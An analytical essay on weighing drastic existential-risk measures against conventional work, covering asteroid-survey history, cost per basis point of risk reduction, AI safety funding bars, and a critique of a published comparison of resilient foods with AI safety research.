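# The opportunity cost of drastic measures against existential risk

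## What makes an intervention drastic, and what it competes with

Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out, or survives with its long-term potential permanently and drastically reduced. Governments, universities and charities already pay for work to lower that risk. Some people propose going much further, for example by building sealed shelters, settling other planets or stopping a dangerous technology worldwide. The money and people devoted to such a measure are not available for other work. Its opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of those resources.

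A funder with $100 million could pay for more AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm or escaping human control, or for a sealed refuge whose occupants could outlast a pandemic that killed everyone outside. People have faced roughly this choice. In *Biodefense Shelters*, the blogger vaniver recalls that in 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange, had a lot of money it wanted to spend. That August a group met at Wytham Abbey, near Oxford, to look into protection against pandemics that could kill all humans. They judged shelters to be of low value and mostly stopped putting resources into them. *bioweapons shelter project launch*, a proposal from about the same time, was more enthusiastic about shelters, but it estimated that one refuge could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so $100 million might not be enough to complete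 one.

### Risk, expected value and the alternative

The definition of existential risk above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which divides existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity could go extinct, stagnate forever below the level of technology it could have reached, reach that level in a dismally flawed way, or reach it in good shape and ruin things afterwards. One of Bostrom's examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A measure against one existential risk could therefore bring about another if it went badly enough.

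Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total risk this century at 10 to 20%, and he warns that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgment. He attributes the great bulk of the risk to human activity, especially future technologies. Conventional work, meaning the established and funded ways of reducing existential risk, therefore consists largely of AI safety research, biosecurity and arms control. In *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, Snyder-Beattie and Alley list projects that a biosecurity budget could fund, such as a centre for detecting biological threats early. They thought most of these projects could each cut catastrophic biological risk by more than about 1% in relative terms, though they had not investigated the details thoroughly. A 1% cut would lower a risk of 3% to 2.97%.

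Reductions this small matter because of their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand, saves 800,000 of the world's roughly eight billion people in expectation, although by far the most likely result is that the measure makes no difference to anyone. Bostrom also counts future people. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

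Numbers like that make nearly any measure that lowers the risk seem worth nearly any sacrifice, but they multiply the value of the alternatives by the same factor. Let V be the value of humanity's future, and suppose that the refuge lowers existential risk by *a* and the research lowers it by *b*. The refuge is worth *a*V and the research *b*V, so the refuge is worth more only if *a* is larger than *b*. The size of V doesn't affect this choice unless the two measures protect different stretches of the future.

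To illustrate the opportunity cost, suppose that spending $100 million on research would lower existential risk by 0.02 percentage points, while spending it on a refuge would lower the risk by 0.01. A funder who chooses the refuge reduces the risk, but leaves it 0.01 points higher than the research would have. Bostrom argues for concentrating on existential risk because altruism is too scarce to waste on less effective projects. His argument applies equally to choosing among ways of reducing existential risk.

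### Four ways of being drastic

An intervention is drastic if it is far more expensive, coercive, irreversible or novel than current practice. These properties often occur separately, and they cause different problems. An expensive measure leaves less money for alternatives. A coercive measure burdens people who never agreed to it and who may resist. If an irreversible measure turns out to be a mistake, it can't be corrected, and if a measure has no precedent, it is hard to know whether it would work.

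Five proposals show how differently the properties combine:

- **Resilient foods**, such as mushrooms grown on dead trees or protein from bacteria that digest natural gas, could feed people after a catastrophe that blocked the sunlight, and research on them is unusual but cheap, voluntary and easy to stop.
- **A sealed refuge** is expensive and has only partial precedents, though its occupants can be volunteers and its owner can close it.
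- **A self-sustaining settlement in space** would cost far more than a refuge and has no precedent, and although nobody need go unwillingly, it would be hard to undo once people had grown up there.
- **A worldwide halt to a technology** may need little public spending, but it must bind those who object, its nearest precedents are narrower bans such as the one on biological weapons, and governments that lift it cannot recover the lost years.
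- **Universal surveillance**, the monitoring of everyone so that no small group can prepare a catastrophe unnoticed, would be costly, coercive by design, untried on a world scale and perhaps permanent, since it would help whoever ran it to stay in power.

*[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, names several partial analogues for a closed refuge or colony, including nuclear submarines, Antarctic bases, the International Space Station and Biosphere 2, an Arizona experiment that sealed people inside an artificial ecosystem. None of these quite matches a refuge meant to preserve the species, but engineers can learn from each.

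A plan to feed billions of people on mushrooms and bacteria stands out on only one of the four criteria, novelty, although it sounds extreme. If the research fails, the funder loses a modest sum and can spend next year's money elsewhere. Halting a technology is far more drastic, even though it sounds more like ordinary politics.

### How asteroid surveys became ordinary

Novelty also wears off. For a long time, surveying the sky for asteroids to work out whether any will hit Earth was close to a joke, but governments now treat it as routine.

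Clark Chapman, an astronomer who took part in the early discussions, writes in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) that the threat was "virtually unknown" until about 1980. In the late 1960s an engineering class at MIT had worked out what to do about an asteroid on a collision course, but nothing came of it. Then geologists found evidence that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and space probes photographed many cratered worlds. In 1989 an asteroid passed close to Earth without warning, and the next year Congress told NASA to study the problem. This led to a 1992 plan for six new telescopes, called the Spaceguard Survey. Landis, Johnson and Fast, in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, put the cost at about $50 million for the hardware and another $10 to $15 million a year to run it.

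Nobody built it, and according to *Planetary Defense* (France, 2000), NASA bought no new telescopes and provided much less than $1 million for the work. Martin France, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, wrote that senior people in defence and science raised their eyebrows at the subject both at cocktail parties and in budget hearings, and that any agency that took part risked looking foolish. He called this the "giggle factor". David Morrison, who had chaired the workshop behind the plan, told Congress in testimony published by SpaceRef (2002) that ten years earlier the idea had found very little recognition or support outside the committee he was addressing.

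People took the threat of impacts more seriously after astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994. In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. It adapted old, little-used telescopes and spent only $2 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*, which also reported that astronomers still complained of people laughing at the subject. NASA nonetheless reached its goal at the end of 2010, about two years late.

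Spending later increased. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of NASA's official history of the subject, reports that it rose from under $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014 because of a government plan to send astronauts to an asteroid, which had little to do with the danger. By 2022, planetary defence as a whole received about $150 million a year. The latest audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), puts the number of known objects near Earth's orbit at more than 38,000 and the budget for a new space telescope at $1.6 billion. It also cites a poll in which six in ten Americans ranked asteroid monitoring among NASA's top priorities.

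So ridicule is poor evidence that a measure is extreme. But the example of asteroid surveys may not generalize far. The surveys never forced anyone to do anything, astronomers could have stopped them at any time, and the whole 1992 plan would have cost about $300 million over 25 years. People only had to get used to their novelty, and nothing in the surveys' history suggests that people get used to coercion in the same way, or that they should. The surveys are also a success chosen with hindsight, and many other ideas that seemed outlandish still do.

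Chapman was making comparisons of this kind in 1998, when the subject was still treated partly as a joke. He thought a better search was worth the cost but ready-to-launch defences certainly were not. He also thought many other hazards, mostly medical, accidental or related to war, deserved more urgent attention. In September 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit as a test, but that was well short of the standing defences he had in mind.

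### What runs short

Money is the easiest scarce resource to count, but skilled people, official attention and trust also run short. The asteroid programme has been short of all of them at some point.

The NASA Office of Inspector General found that, as of May 2025, one full-time civil servant oversaw NASA's planetary defence office, with help from one contractor. The auditors thought this made long-range planning harder. NASA had evidently found $1.6 billion for a telescope but lacked the staff to plan what would come after it.

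In October 2002, a few months before the invasion of Iraq, a House subcommittee hearing on asteroids had to compete for Congress's attention, and a larger budget would not have given Congress more time. The transcript, the House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003), opens with the chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, conceding that the capital was abuzz about Saddam Hussein. He had to argue that long-term threats deserved a hearing too.

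A false alarm can damage trust within a day. In March 1998 astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting Earth in 2028, which others took to mean more than one in a thousand. The story made headlines worldwide, and the next day astronomers corrected the chance to zero. As Chapman points out, no government had begun to spend money on the threat. But the episode damaged the astronomers' credibility, which they might one day need to warn of a real impact.

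A measure can use little of one of these resources and a lot of another, because one can be converted into another only slowly, if at all. A funder can hire existing researchers, but training new ones takes years. It can also hire lobbyists, but it can't give a head of government more time. A refuge needs a great deal of money and some engineers, but hardly any machine-learning researchers or diplomats. A halt to a technology needs little construction, but it takes up the time of negotiators who might otherwise work on arms control, and it draws on the trust of everyone it would bind.

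This affects the funder with $100 million. If AI safety has plenty of good researchers and too little money to employ them, funding the refuge means giving up a lot of research. If the field already has enough money for every competent researcher, another $100 million buys little extra safety, and the opportunity cost of the refuge is much smaller than you would expect from its price.

### The funder's cost and society's cost

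The asteroid survey cost more than NASA's accounts showed. Congress gave it $3.5 million in 2001 and the same again in 2002, but its main searches used Air Force telescopes, and amateur astronomers did much of the tracking with their own equipment. The Air Force also used its telescopes for other work. France records that the Air Force cut one search to six nights a month in early 1998, and that in September it removed the camera altogether while it modernised its own system.

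For a refuge, what the buyer spends is nearly the same as what society gives up, because the $100 million pays for concrete, air filters and salaries. A worldwide food stockpile would carry an enormous bill, and taking that grain off the market would probably also add to the deaths from malnutrition, which already run into the millions each year. The buyer's accounts would not include the harm to people who went hungry.

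The gap between what a funder spends and what society pays is widest when a small outlay leads to a large government action. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a foundation spends $5 million campaigning for a halt to some technology, that the campaign has a 1% chance of success, and that a halt would cost the world $1 trillion in forgone products and medicines. The expected cost to society is $10 billion, two thousand times what the foundation pays.

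A foundation needs to know the funder's cost to work out how many grants it can afford, but it also needs to know society's cost to judge whether the measure would leave the world better off. Counting only the funder's cost makes coercive measures in particular look better than they are, because coercion gets results at other people's expense. The halt might still be worth $10 billion if it lowered the risk enough, but nobody can tell from a calculation that includes only the $5 million.

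## Comparing options by the price of a small reduction in risk

A basis point of existential risk is 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand. A funder can compare very different measures by dividing the cost of each by the number of basis points it removes. In the invented example of the funder with $100 million, spending the full amount on research lowered the risk by two basis points, while spending it on a refuge lowered the risk by one. The research therefore cost $50 million per basis point and the refuge $100 million.

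The value of the future also cancels out when the measures differ in cost. If two measures reduce the same risk over the same period, someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives will rank them in the same order as someone who counts only the people alive today.

The units are easy to confuse. Cutting a 3% risk to 2.97% removes three basis points, but the same proportional cut in a 0.1% risk removes only a tenth of a basis point. Reducing this century's total risk by one basis point also achieves much less than reducing the risk in every year of the century by one basis point. Some writers use microprobabilities, or chances in a million, and a hundred of those equal one basis point.

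A funding bar is the highest price per basis point that a funder should accept, given its other options. Linch (2021), in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%*, asked other members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, to suggest one. Linch wanted a bar partly to rule out whole fields. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated the existential risk from asteroids at about one in a million this century, which is a hundredth of a basis point. If a basis point is worth $100 million to a funder, removing that risk entirely is worth only $1 million. On those figures, preventing extinction can't justify the price of NASA's $1.6 billion asteroid telescope, so the case for it has to rest on preventing smaller asteroid impacts.

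### What the price depends on

Suggested limits on the price of a small reduction in existential risk range from a few million dollars to many billions, partly because people have answered different questions. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) distinguishes three: what humanity's survival is worth, how cheap a measure must be to beat spending on global health, and how cheaply a funder could buy the same reduction in risk elsewhere.

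Estimates of the value of survival are very high. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* includes a calculation, made for a newsletter of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would pass a government's cost-benefit test at any price below $16.5 trillion, or $165 billion per basis point. Such estimates are high mainly because governments put a high value on each life. US agencies routinely use $10 million or more (Jones 2025, *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*). Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports preventing catastrophes even without giving special weight to the distant future. A legislature deciding whether to raise its budget for preventing catastrophes needs an estimate like this.

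Global health is a harder benchmark to beat. The best health charities save a life for roughly $5,000. One person who replied to Linch multiplied that by one ten-thousandth of seven billion people and got $3.5 billion per basis point. The newsletter calculation gives $2.34 billion. If reducing risk by a basis point costs more than amounts like these, a donor who cares only about people alive now would save more of them by paying for malaria nets.

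But for a funder that has already committed its money to reducing existential risk, the opportunity cost of an option depends on the price of the best other way to reduce that risk, not on the price of malaria nets. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. He once worked out that a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but paying that much would have made no sense because excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a refuge that costs $2 billion per basis point would pass the government's test and narrowly beat the health charities. But if good research is still available at $100 million per basis point, a funder that chooses the refuge gives up twenty basis points of risk reduction for every one it gets.

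Comparing options by price also avoids having to estimate what reducing existential risk by a basis point is worth, which hardly anyone can do reliably. NunoSempere tried in 2021, and his estimates ranged from $70 billion to $100 trillion, mostly because he varied how steeply he discounted future years.

### Three bars built from rough estimates

NunoSempere posted his own bars in July 2026, but he wrote them years earlier for SoGive, an organisation that evaluates charities, so their inputs are old. He chose a plausible low and high value for each input, fitted a probability distribution to each pair, and combined the distributions.

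The most demanding bar rests on the idea that spending all of funders' money to eliminate existential risk would be a good outcome. He assumes that they have $3 billion to $15 billion and that the risk is 7 to 30% over roughly the next hundred years, or 700 to 3,000 basis points. Dividing the money by the risk gives a mean of about $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million. He thinks funders should be eager to pay for anything cheaper. They could pay more per basis point if they had more money, but would have to pay less if the risk were greater.

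He set a threshold from AI safety research by dividing the field's cost by the reduction in existential risk it might have achieved. He assumed that 300 to 10,000 people had worked in the field for three to seven years each, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and had lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. This gives a price of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $26.7 million. A project that costs more than this per basis point is a worse use of money than something a donor can easily fund, such as a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers.

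The weak point is the figure for what the field has achieved. NunoSempere reasoned only that it must be more than negligible and was definitely below 5 percentage points, and chose 2 as a reasonable upper limit. SoGive suspected that the field had achieved more than that, with fewer people. NunoSempere also left out possible harm, although he thinks the field may have done some by drawing less scrupulous people's attention to how powerful AI could become.

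The mean price in the same model is about $94 billion per basis point, far above the median of $26.7 million. This is because the research achieved almost nothing in some of the simulated cases, and dividing by almost nothing gives an enormous price. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should instead average the basis points bought per dollar. That average is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or $7.4 million per basis point. The bar could therefore be $7.4 million or $26.7 million on the same evidence, and this funder should use the lower figure.

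To set an upper limit on the price of a basis point, NunoSempere imagined a "mega Manhattan project" in which 10 to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years, at wages of $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and bring existential risk down from 100% to zero. The median cost is about $32 trillion, or roughly $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. He would reject outright any measure that costs more per basis point, because even a worldwide effort at that price could not solve the problem. He admits that a limit on what humanity can spend doesn't strictly limit what a small donor should pay. The figure also assumes that existential catastrophe is otherwise certain. If the same project removed a risk of 10%, each basis point would cost about $32 billion.

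### What others have been willing to pay

Linch was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point of risk reduction if the estimate behind a project was resilient, and would go up to $300 million for something urgent. At $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding a project straight away but thought it deserved research and seed money. At well over $10 billion, he was against funding a project.

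He worked backwards to these numbers from the price of one project, which he didn't name, that people had at first rejected but came to accept over a few years. He used that price as a guide to the threshold for funding, then adjusted for his own optimism about the project and for the money he expected the movement to attract. In 2022 he added that the figures were off the cuff and that he worried about people basing large decisions on them. He thought there were more reasons to raise them than to lower them, but that paying too much would do more damage than paying too little.

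Some of the gap between his $100 million and NunoSempere's $5.4 million comes from different assumptions about how much money there was. People in the 2021 discussion thought effective altruists might have $50 billion between them. If funders spent all of that to remove a risk of 7 to 30%, they would pay $17 million to $71 million per basis point. A friend of Linch made a similar calculation, adjusted for diminishing returns, and got figures slightly below his.

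Later bars are of a similar size. In autumn 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities screened ideas for large projects in a series called *Scalable longtermist projects*, with a median bar of roughly $500 million per basis point. *Introducing Impact List* presents a 2026 website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. For AI safety, the site uses a cost of $1.2 million per microprobability, or $120 million per basis point. Language models produced most of the site's estimates, and its creator says it doesn't yet separate the average effect of donations from the effect of an additional donation.

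Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave a much higher figure in an interview, Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. The figure was $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. According to replies to Linch, the estimate was for research into responding faster to new pathogens, and Cotra regarded it as conservative and thought AI work was more cost-effective. The foundation wanted to know whether protecting the long-term future could absorb a great deal of money and still beat global health. Treating $20 billion per basis point as a ceiling for existential risk projects would be a serious misreading. At that price, such projects wouldn't even beat global health for a donor who counts only living people, because they would cost about $25,000 per life saved,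 five times as much as a good malaria charity.

| Source | Price per basis point | What it is based on | Basis points for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, demanding bar | $5.4 million | All the money, divided by all the risk | 19 |
| NunoSempere, AI safety research | $26.7 million | Past work in the field | 3.7 |
| *Introducing Impact List* | $120 million | Donations to AI safety | 0.8 |
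| Linch | $100 million to $1 billion | Judgment about the next grants | 0.1 to 1 |
| *Scalable longtermist projects* | $500 million | Screening of large new projects | 0.2 |
| NunoSempere, upper limit | $3 billion | The largest effort humanity could make | 0.03 |
| Cotra, in Wiblin and Harris | $20 billion | Comparison with global health | 0.005 |

Several of these estimates fall between $100 million and $1 billion, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One estimator mentioned by NunoSempere derived his prices from Linch's. Another respondent got $34 million to $340 million by first assuming how much better existential risk grants were than health grants, a method he called wrong. The estimates are still useful for sorting options. A drastic measure that costs $5 billion per basis point is acceptable only by Cotra's figure, which was an answer to a different question, while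 one that costs $3 million is acceptable by all of them. For measures in between, the decision depends on how much the next dollar spent on conventional work would reduce risk.

### How new money and staff move the bar

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly since most of these bars were proposed. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019. The grant platform Manifund has published a table of funders whose rows add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. In the table, Coefficient Giving's funding rises from $409 million to about $1 billion, more than half of the 2026 total, and the OpenAI Foundation's rises from nothing to $250 million.

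These totals are approximate. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which accompanies the table, some money appears in two rows when one funder gives to another. Its notes show that the compiler took one of the 2026 figures from a job advertisement and extrapolated another from half a year's grants. The table also covers only grantmakers, so it leaves out what AI companies pay their own safety staff. Even so, spending at the 2026 rate would use up $3 billion, the low end of NunoSempere's assumed capital, in less than two years.

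His demanding bar therefore needs updating. If funding continued at the 2026 rate for ten years, it would total $18.5 billion, and dividing that by his range for the risk gives $6 million to $26 million per basis point. Anyone who now thinks the risk is higher than he did should use a figure nearer the bottom of that range.

Figures for staff are older. NunoSempere cites a 2022 count by 80,000 Hours of between 100 and 800 full-time equivalents in AI safety. The grants expected in 2026 could employ more than 12,000 people at $150,000 each, about fifteen times the top of that range. The field has presumably grown a great deal since 2022, and some of the money will go to computing and higher salaries. But if the number of skilled researchers and managers has grown more slowly than funding, funders are increasingly competing for the same people. As early as 2021, one respondent to Linch thought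 the movement had plenty of money and was held back by other things. He doubted that anyone could greatly expand the best projects without making them less cost-effective, and would have paid $1 billion per basis point.

It is therefore reasonable to accept a higher price than before, especially for a measure such as a refuge, which needs few of the people who are scarce in AI safety. How much higher depends on how fast the returns to conventional work fall as that work expands.

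### Why the next dollar buys less than the average one

Funders usually pay for the most promising projects first, so later dollars tend to achieve less. A field's marginal cost-effectiveness is how much its next dollar would achieve, while its average cost-effectiveness is everything it has achieved divided by everything it has spent. The opportunity cost depends only on the marginal figure, because the funder's decision can't change what has already been spent.

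In a simple logarithmic model of falling returns, each doubling of total spending reduces risk by the same amount. The published comparison of resilient foods with AI safety research also uses this model. If a field has spent S dollars in total, the risk it has removed grows with *k* ln S, where the constant *k* measures the field's productivity, and its next dollar removes *k*/S.

Suppose that conventional work has absorbed $10 billion. The next dollar then reduces risk by *k*/10 billion, so if *k* is one percentage point, the next basis point costs about $100 million. But as spending grew from $10 million to $10 billion, the field removed 6.9 percentage points of risk at an average of only about $14 million per basis point. A new measure priced at $50 million per basis point looks expensive against that average, at more than three times the price, but it costs half as much as the next basis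 point from conventional work. NunoSempere's bars of $5.4 million and $26.7 million are both averages, so the marginal price could be several times higher. This is a good reason to give Linch's range more weight when judging a new proposal.

Now suppose that a new option is one-hundredth as productive, with a constant of *k*/100, but has received only $10 million. Its next dollar buys (*k*/100)/10 million, or *k*/1 billion, which is ten times what a dollar buys in conventional work. This advantage shrinks as spending on the new option grows. Once spending reaches $100 million, the next dollar buys *k*/10 billion, the same as in conventional work, and the funder should stop favouring the new option.

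Getting to that point takes another $90 million. With *k* at one percentage point, that sum removes 2.3 basis points if spent on the new option and 0.9 if spent on conventional work. Spending more on the new option gradually wastes the gain. An extra $370 million in total for the new option would achieve about as much as the same sum spent conventionally, and an extra $1 billion would achieve less than half as much. The new option's tenfold advantage at the margin therefore justifies spending another $90 million on it, but not moving the whole budget.

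The example depends heavily on its constants, which in practice are guesses. The formula also favours neglected options by design. If people had spent only $1 million on the new option and the constant were the same, its next dollar would have been a hundred times as valuable as a dollar spent on conventional work, instead of ten times. As spending approaches zero, the value of the next dollar grows without limit, which can't be right for a measure that needs years of research before it protects anyone. Few people have spent anything on most drastic measures, so an estimate that assumes logarithmic returns can make them look good simply because they are new.

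### Projects that cannot start small

Research on mushrooms can still be useful if a funder stops paying for it after $90 million, but a half-built refuge protects nobody. When a project works only if completed, the funder has to compare its total benefit with everything the money would otherwise have achieved.

Suppose that a settlement beyond Earth costs $5 billion and that the money comes out of the $10 billion conventional programme. The least effective projects are cut first, so each further dollar cut gives up more risk reduction. The first dollar gives up *k*/10 billion, and once $5 billion is gone, the next gives up twice that. The total loss is *k* ln(10/5), which is 0.69*k*. If *k* is one percentage point, the settlement must reduce risk by 69 basis points to break even, compared with 50 if the first dollar's rate applied to the whole $5 billion. This lowers the most the funder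 should pay per basis point from $100 million to about $72 million.

The correction matters only for projects that are large compared with the field they draw on. Taking $300 million from the same $10 billion for a refuge forgoes 3.05 basis points of risk reduction, against 3.00 at the marginal rate, and no estimate of a refuge's benefits is precise enough for that difference to matter. A $5 billion project, by contrast, would take more than two and a half times the total AI safety grants expected in 2026.

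The comparison also depends on where the money comes from. If a new donor arrives with $5 billion, conventional work keeps its $10 billion, and the alternative to the settlement is to expand that work to $15 billion. Because returns are falling, the expansion would remove only *k* ln(15/10), or 41 basis points. A settlement that removed 50 basis points would be a better use of the donor's $5 billion, but paying for it by cutting existing programmes would leave humanity at greater risk.

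## A published comparison: foods without sunlight against AI safety research

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared how much a dollar would improve humanity's long-term prospects if spent on foods that need little or no sunlight or on AI safety research. They chose AI safety for the comparison because people who work on existential risk generally rank it first. The foods were more cost-effective in both versions of their model, sometimes by a factor of hundreds.

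Three of the four authors are associated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation that researches these foods and could gain funding from the result. Many of the inputs are opinions, so it matters whose they are, though the association doesn't make the result wrong.

### Feeding people after the sun goes dark

The worst catastrophe in the model is a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Smoke from burning cities could block the sun for five to ten years, causing a nuclear winter in which most crops would fail. The world stores only about half a year's food. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would die if the darkness lasted five years.

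The resilient foods include mushrooms, protein from bacteria, and sugar that factories make from plant fibre. They also include seaweed and greenhouse crops, which need less light than most crops. The money in the comparison would pay for planning, research and pilot plants, so that governments and companies could expand production quickly after a catastrophe. It would not pay to produce the food in advance. The foods are therefore a fallback, and can't prevent deaths from blast or fire.

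Mass starvation would be horrific, but not necessarily an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might rebuild. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest several reasons why they might not. Most of the easily accessible fossil fuels and minerals are gone, and the trauma might lead to global totalitarianism or to worse values, which powerful AI systems could later make permanent. Their analysis also includes smaller shocks that might lead to larger wars by cutting world food production by about 10%, such as a regional nuclear war, a crop disease or bad weather in several farming regions at once.

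### How the model works

The two versions of the model have the same structure but different inputs. One takes several inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and others from earlier work by Denkenberger. Anders Sandberg, one of the authors, supplied the inputs for the other. The averages are:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and research | $80 million | $40 million |
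| Years for which the work stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the work would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of humanity's potential lost in a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |

Humanity's potential here means the value of its long-term future. Losing 1% of it for certain counts the same as a 1% chance of losing all of it, so the results convert into basis points.

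In the survey version, a 0.6% yearly chance of war adds up to about 12% over 20 years. Multiplying that by 42% and 30% gives a risk reduction of 1.5 percentage points, or about 150 basis points. The foods cost $80 million, or roughly $0.5 million per basis point, even without counting the smaller shocks. Sandberg's averages give about $0.8 million per basis point. He thought a war would do much less lasting damage, but that the research would stay useful for longer.

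The estimated chance of war may be too low. In the survey version, it comes from an engineering-style analysis of how false alarms could lead to war, which the authors adjusted downwards because there had been no such war in 47 years. It leaves out deliberate attacks and wars involving China.

For AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues adapted a model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The model covers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as people. Averaging the estimates from two methods gives an existential risk of about 5%. They assume that about 500 researchers will be working on safety when such systems arrive, and that doubling the total work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes.

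On average, each of the 500 extra researchers in that doubling would avert 0.006% of the bad outcomes. Because returns are logarithmic, the first would avert about 1.4 times the average. A researcher who joins now also draws in others, eventually adding 2.3 researchers in total, including the original one. One new researcher therefore reduces existential risk by about a tenth of a basis point. A career costs $6 million, so reducing the risk costs nearly $60 million per basis point.

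Like NunoSempere, the authors gave each input a range rather than only an average. They used a Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws a value from every range and calculates the result, up to 32,000 times. They could then report the ratio of the average results and what they call their confidence, the share of draws in which the foods beat AI safety.

### The first dollar and the 100 millionth

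The answer depends on which dollar the funder is considering. Under $1 million had gone directly into the foods, so logarithmic returns make the first new dollar far more valuable than the 100 millionth. For AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that the field would receive $3 billion anyway, and calculated what a further dollar would add. The published results are:

| Dollar spent on foods | Ratio to AI safety, survey version | Confidence | Ratio to AI safety, Sandberg's version | Confidence |
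|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average dollar | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 3 to 4 | 93% |

The ratios for the average dollar are several times smaller than we would expect from the prices calculated above. A few extreme draws can change an average a lot, and the authors consider the confidence figures more robust than the ratios.

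A confidence of 84% means that the foods won in 84% of the draws, given the model's structure and the ranges its builders chose. It doesn't include the chance that they chose badly. Denkenberger and colleagues write that uncertainty about the model and about the far future significantly reduces their overall confidence.

They nonetheless recommended spending most of the $100 million within a few years, since a war or an eruption could come at any time. By their figures, AI safety was then receiving about $10 million a year, so the foods would have received more money than AI safety for a while.

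### Eight replies and a borrowed model

ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers and received eight replies. Four came from people affiliated with ALLFED, and two came from the paper's authors. The questions were also leading. One asked how much the foods would reduce the long-term harm of a war, which presumes that they would. The authors acknowledge these problems and expect them to bias the results in favour of the foods.

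An earlier version of the paper makes the survey look even less reliable. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (Denkenberger, 2018) reports replies from seven of 31 researchers, who on average put the loss of humanity's potential from a full-scale nuclear war at 17%, compared with 42% in the published paper. An eighth reply cannot explain the increase, since even an answer of 100% would have raised the average only to 27%. Either some answers changed or the method of averaging them did. The earlier version gave only about 60% confidence for the 100 millionth dollar.

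Readers of the 2018 version also questioned whether nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. Denkenberger replied that experts seemed to put the chance either near 100% or near zero. He calculated the chance of a near-total collapse of existing farmland after a full-scale war to be about 20%, partly because the attackers might aim at missiles and factories instead of cities. The published model has no separate input for this uncertainty. Survey respondents had to allow for it when they estimated the damage from a war, and there is no way to tell whether they did.

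Denkenberger and colleagues varied the inputs for the foods but not those for AI safety, saying that others had already examined the AI inputs. Yet the 3% figure, the share of bad outcomes that doubling the work would avert, is a guess with a range of 0.1% to 10%. If the share were 12% and nothing else changed, AI safety would match the 100 millionth dollar spent on the foods in Sandberg's version.

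The authors looked for the smallest set of pessimistic inputs that would make AI safety more cost-effective than the first new dollar spent on the foods. The survey version needed three: a yearly chance of war of about 0.005%, almost no lasting harm from smaller food shocks, and research that prevents only 3% of a war's long-term damage. Sandberg's version needed two more, a cost of $100 million and a useful life of 30 years.

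The paper describes this result as robust, but it applies to the dollar with the largest lead. The 100 millionth dollar leads by a factor of only about six or four, which also matters to a funder deciding whether to pay for the whole programme. In Sandberg's version, lowering the assumed yearly chance of war from 0.5% to about 0.1% would erase the lead. The test also never takes an input beyond the pessimistic end of its own range, so it could not detect a range that was too narrow.

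### When a safety net invites risk

Moral hazard is the tendency to take greater risks when protected from the consequences. Leaders who know that their country could feed itself through a nuclear winter might fear nuclear war slightly less and so keep more weapons or behave less carefully.

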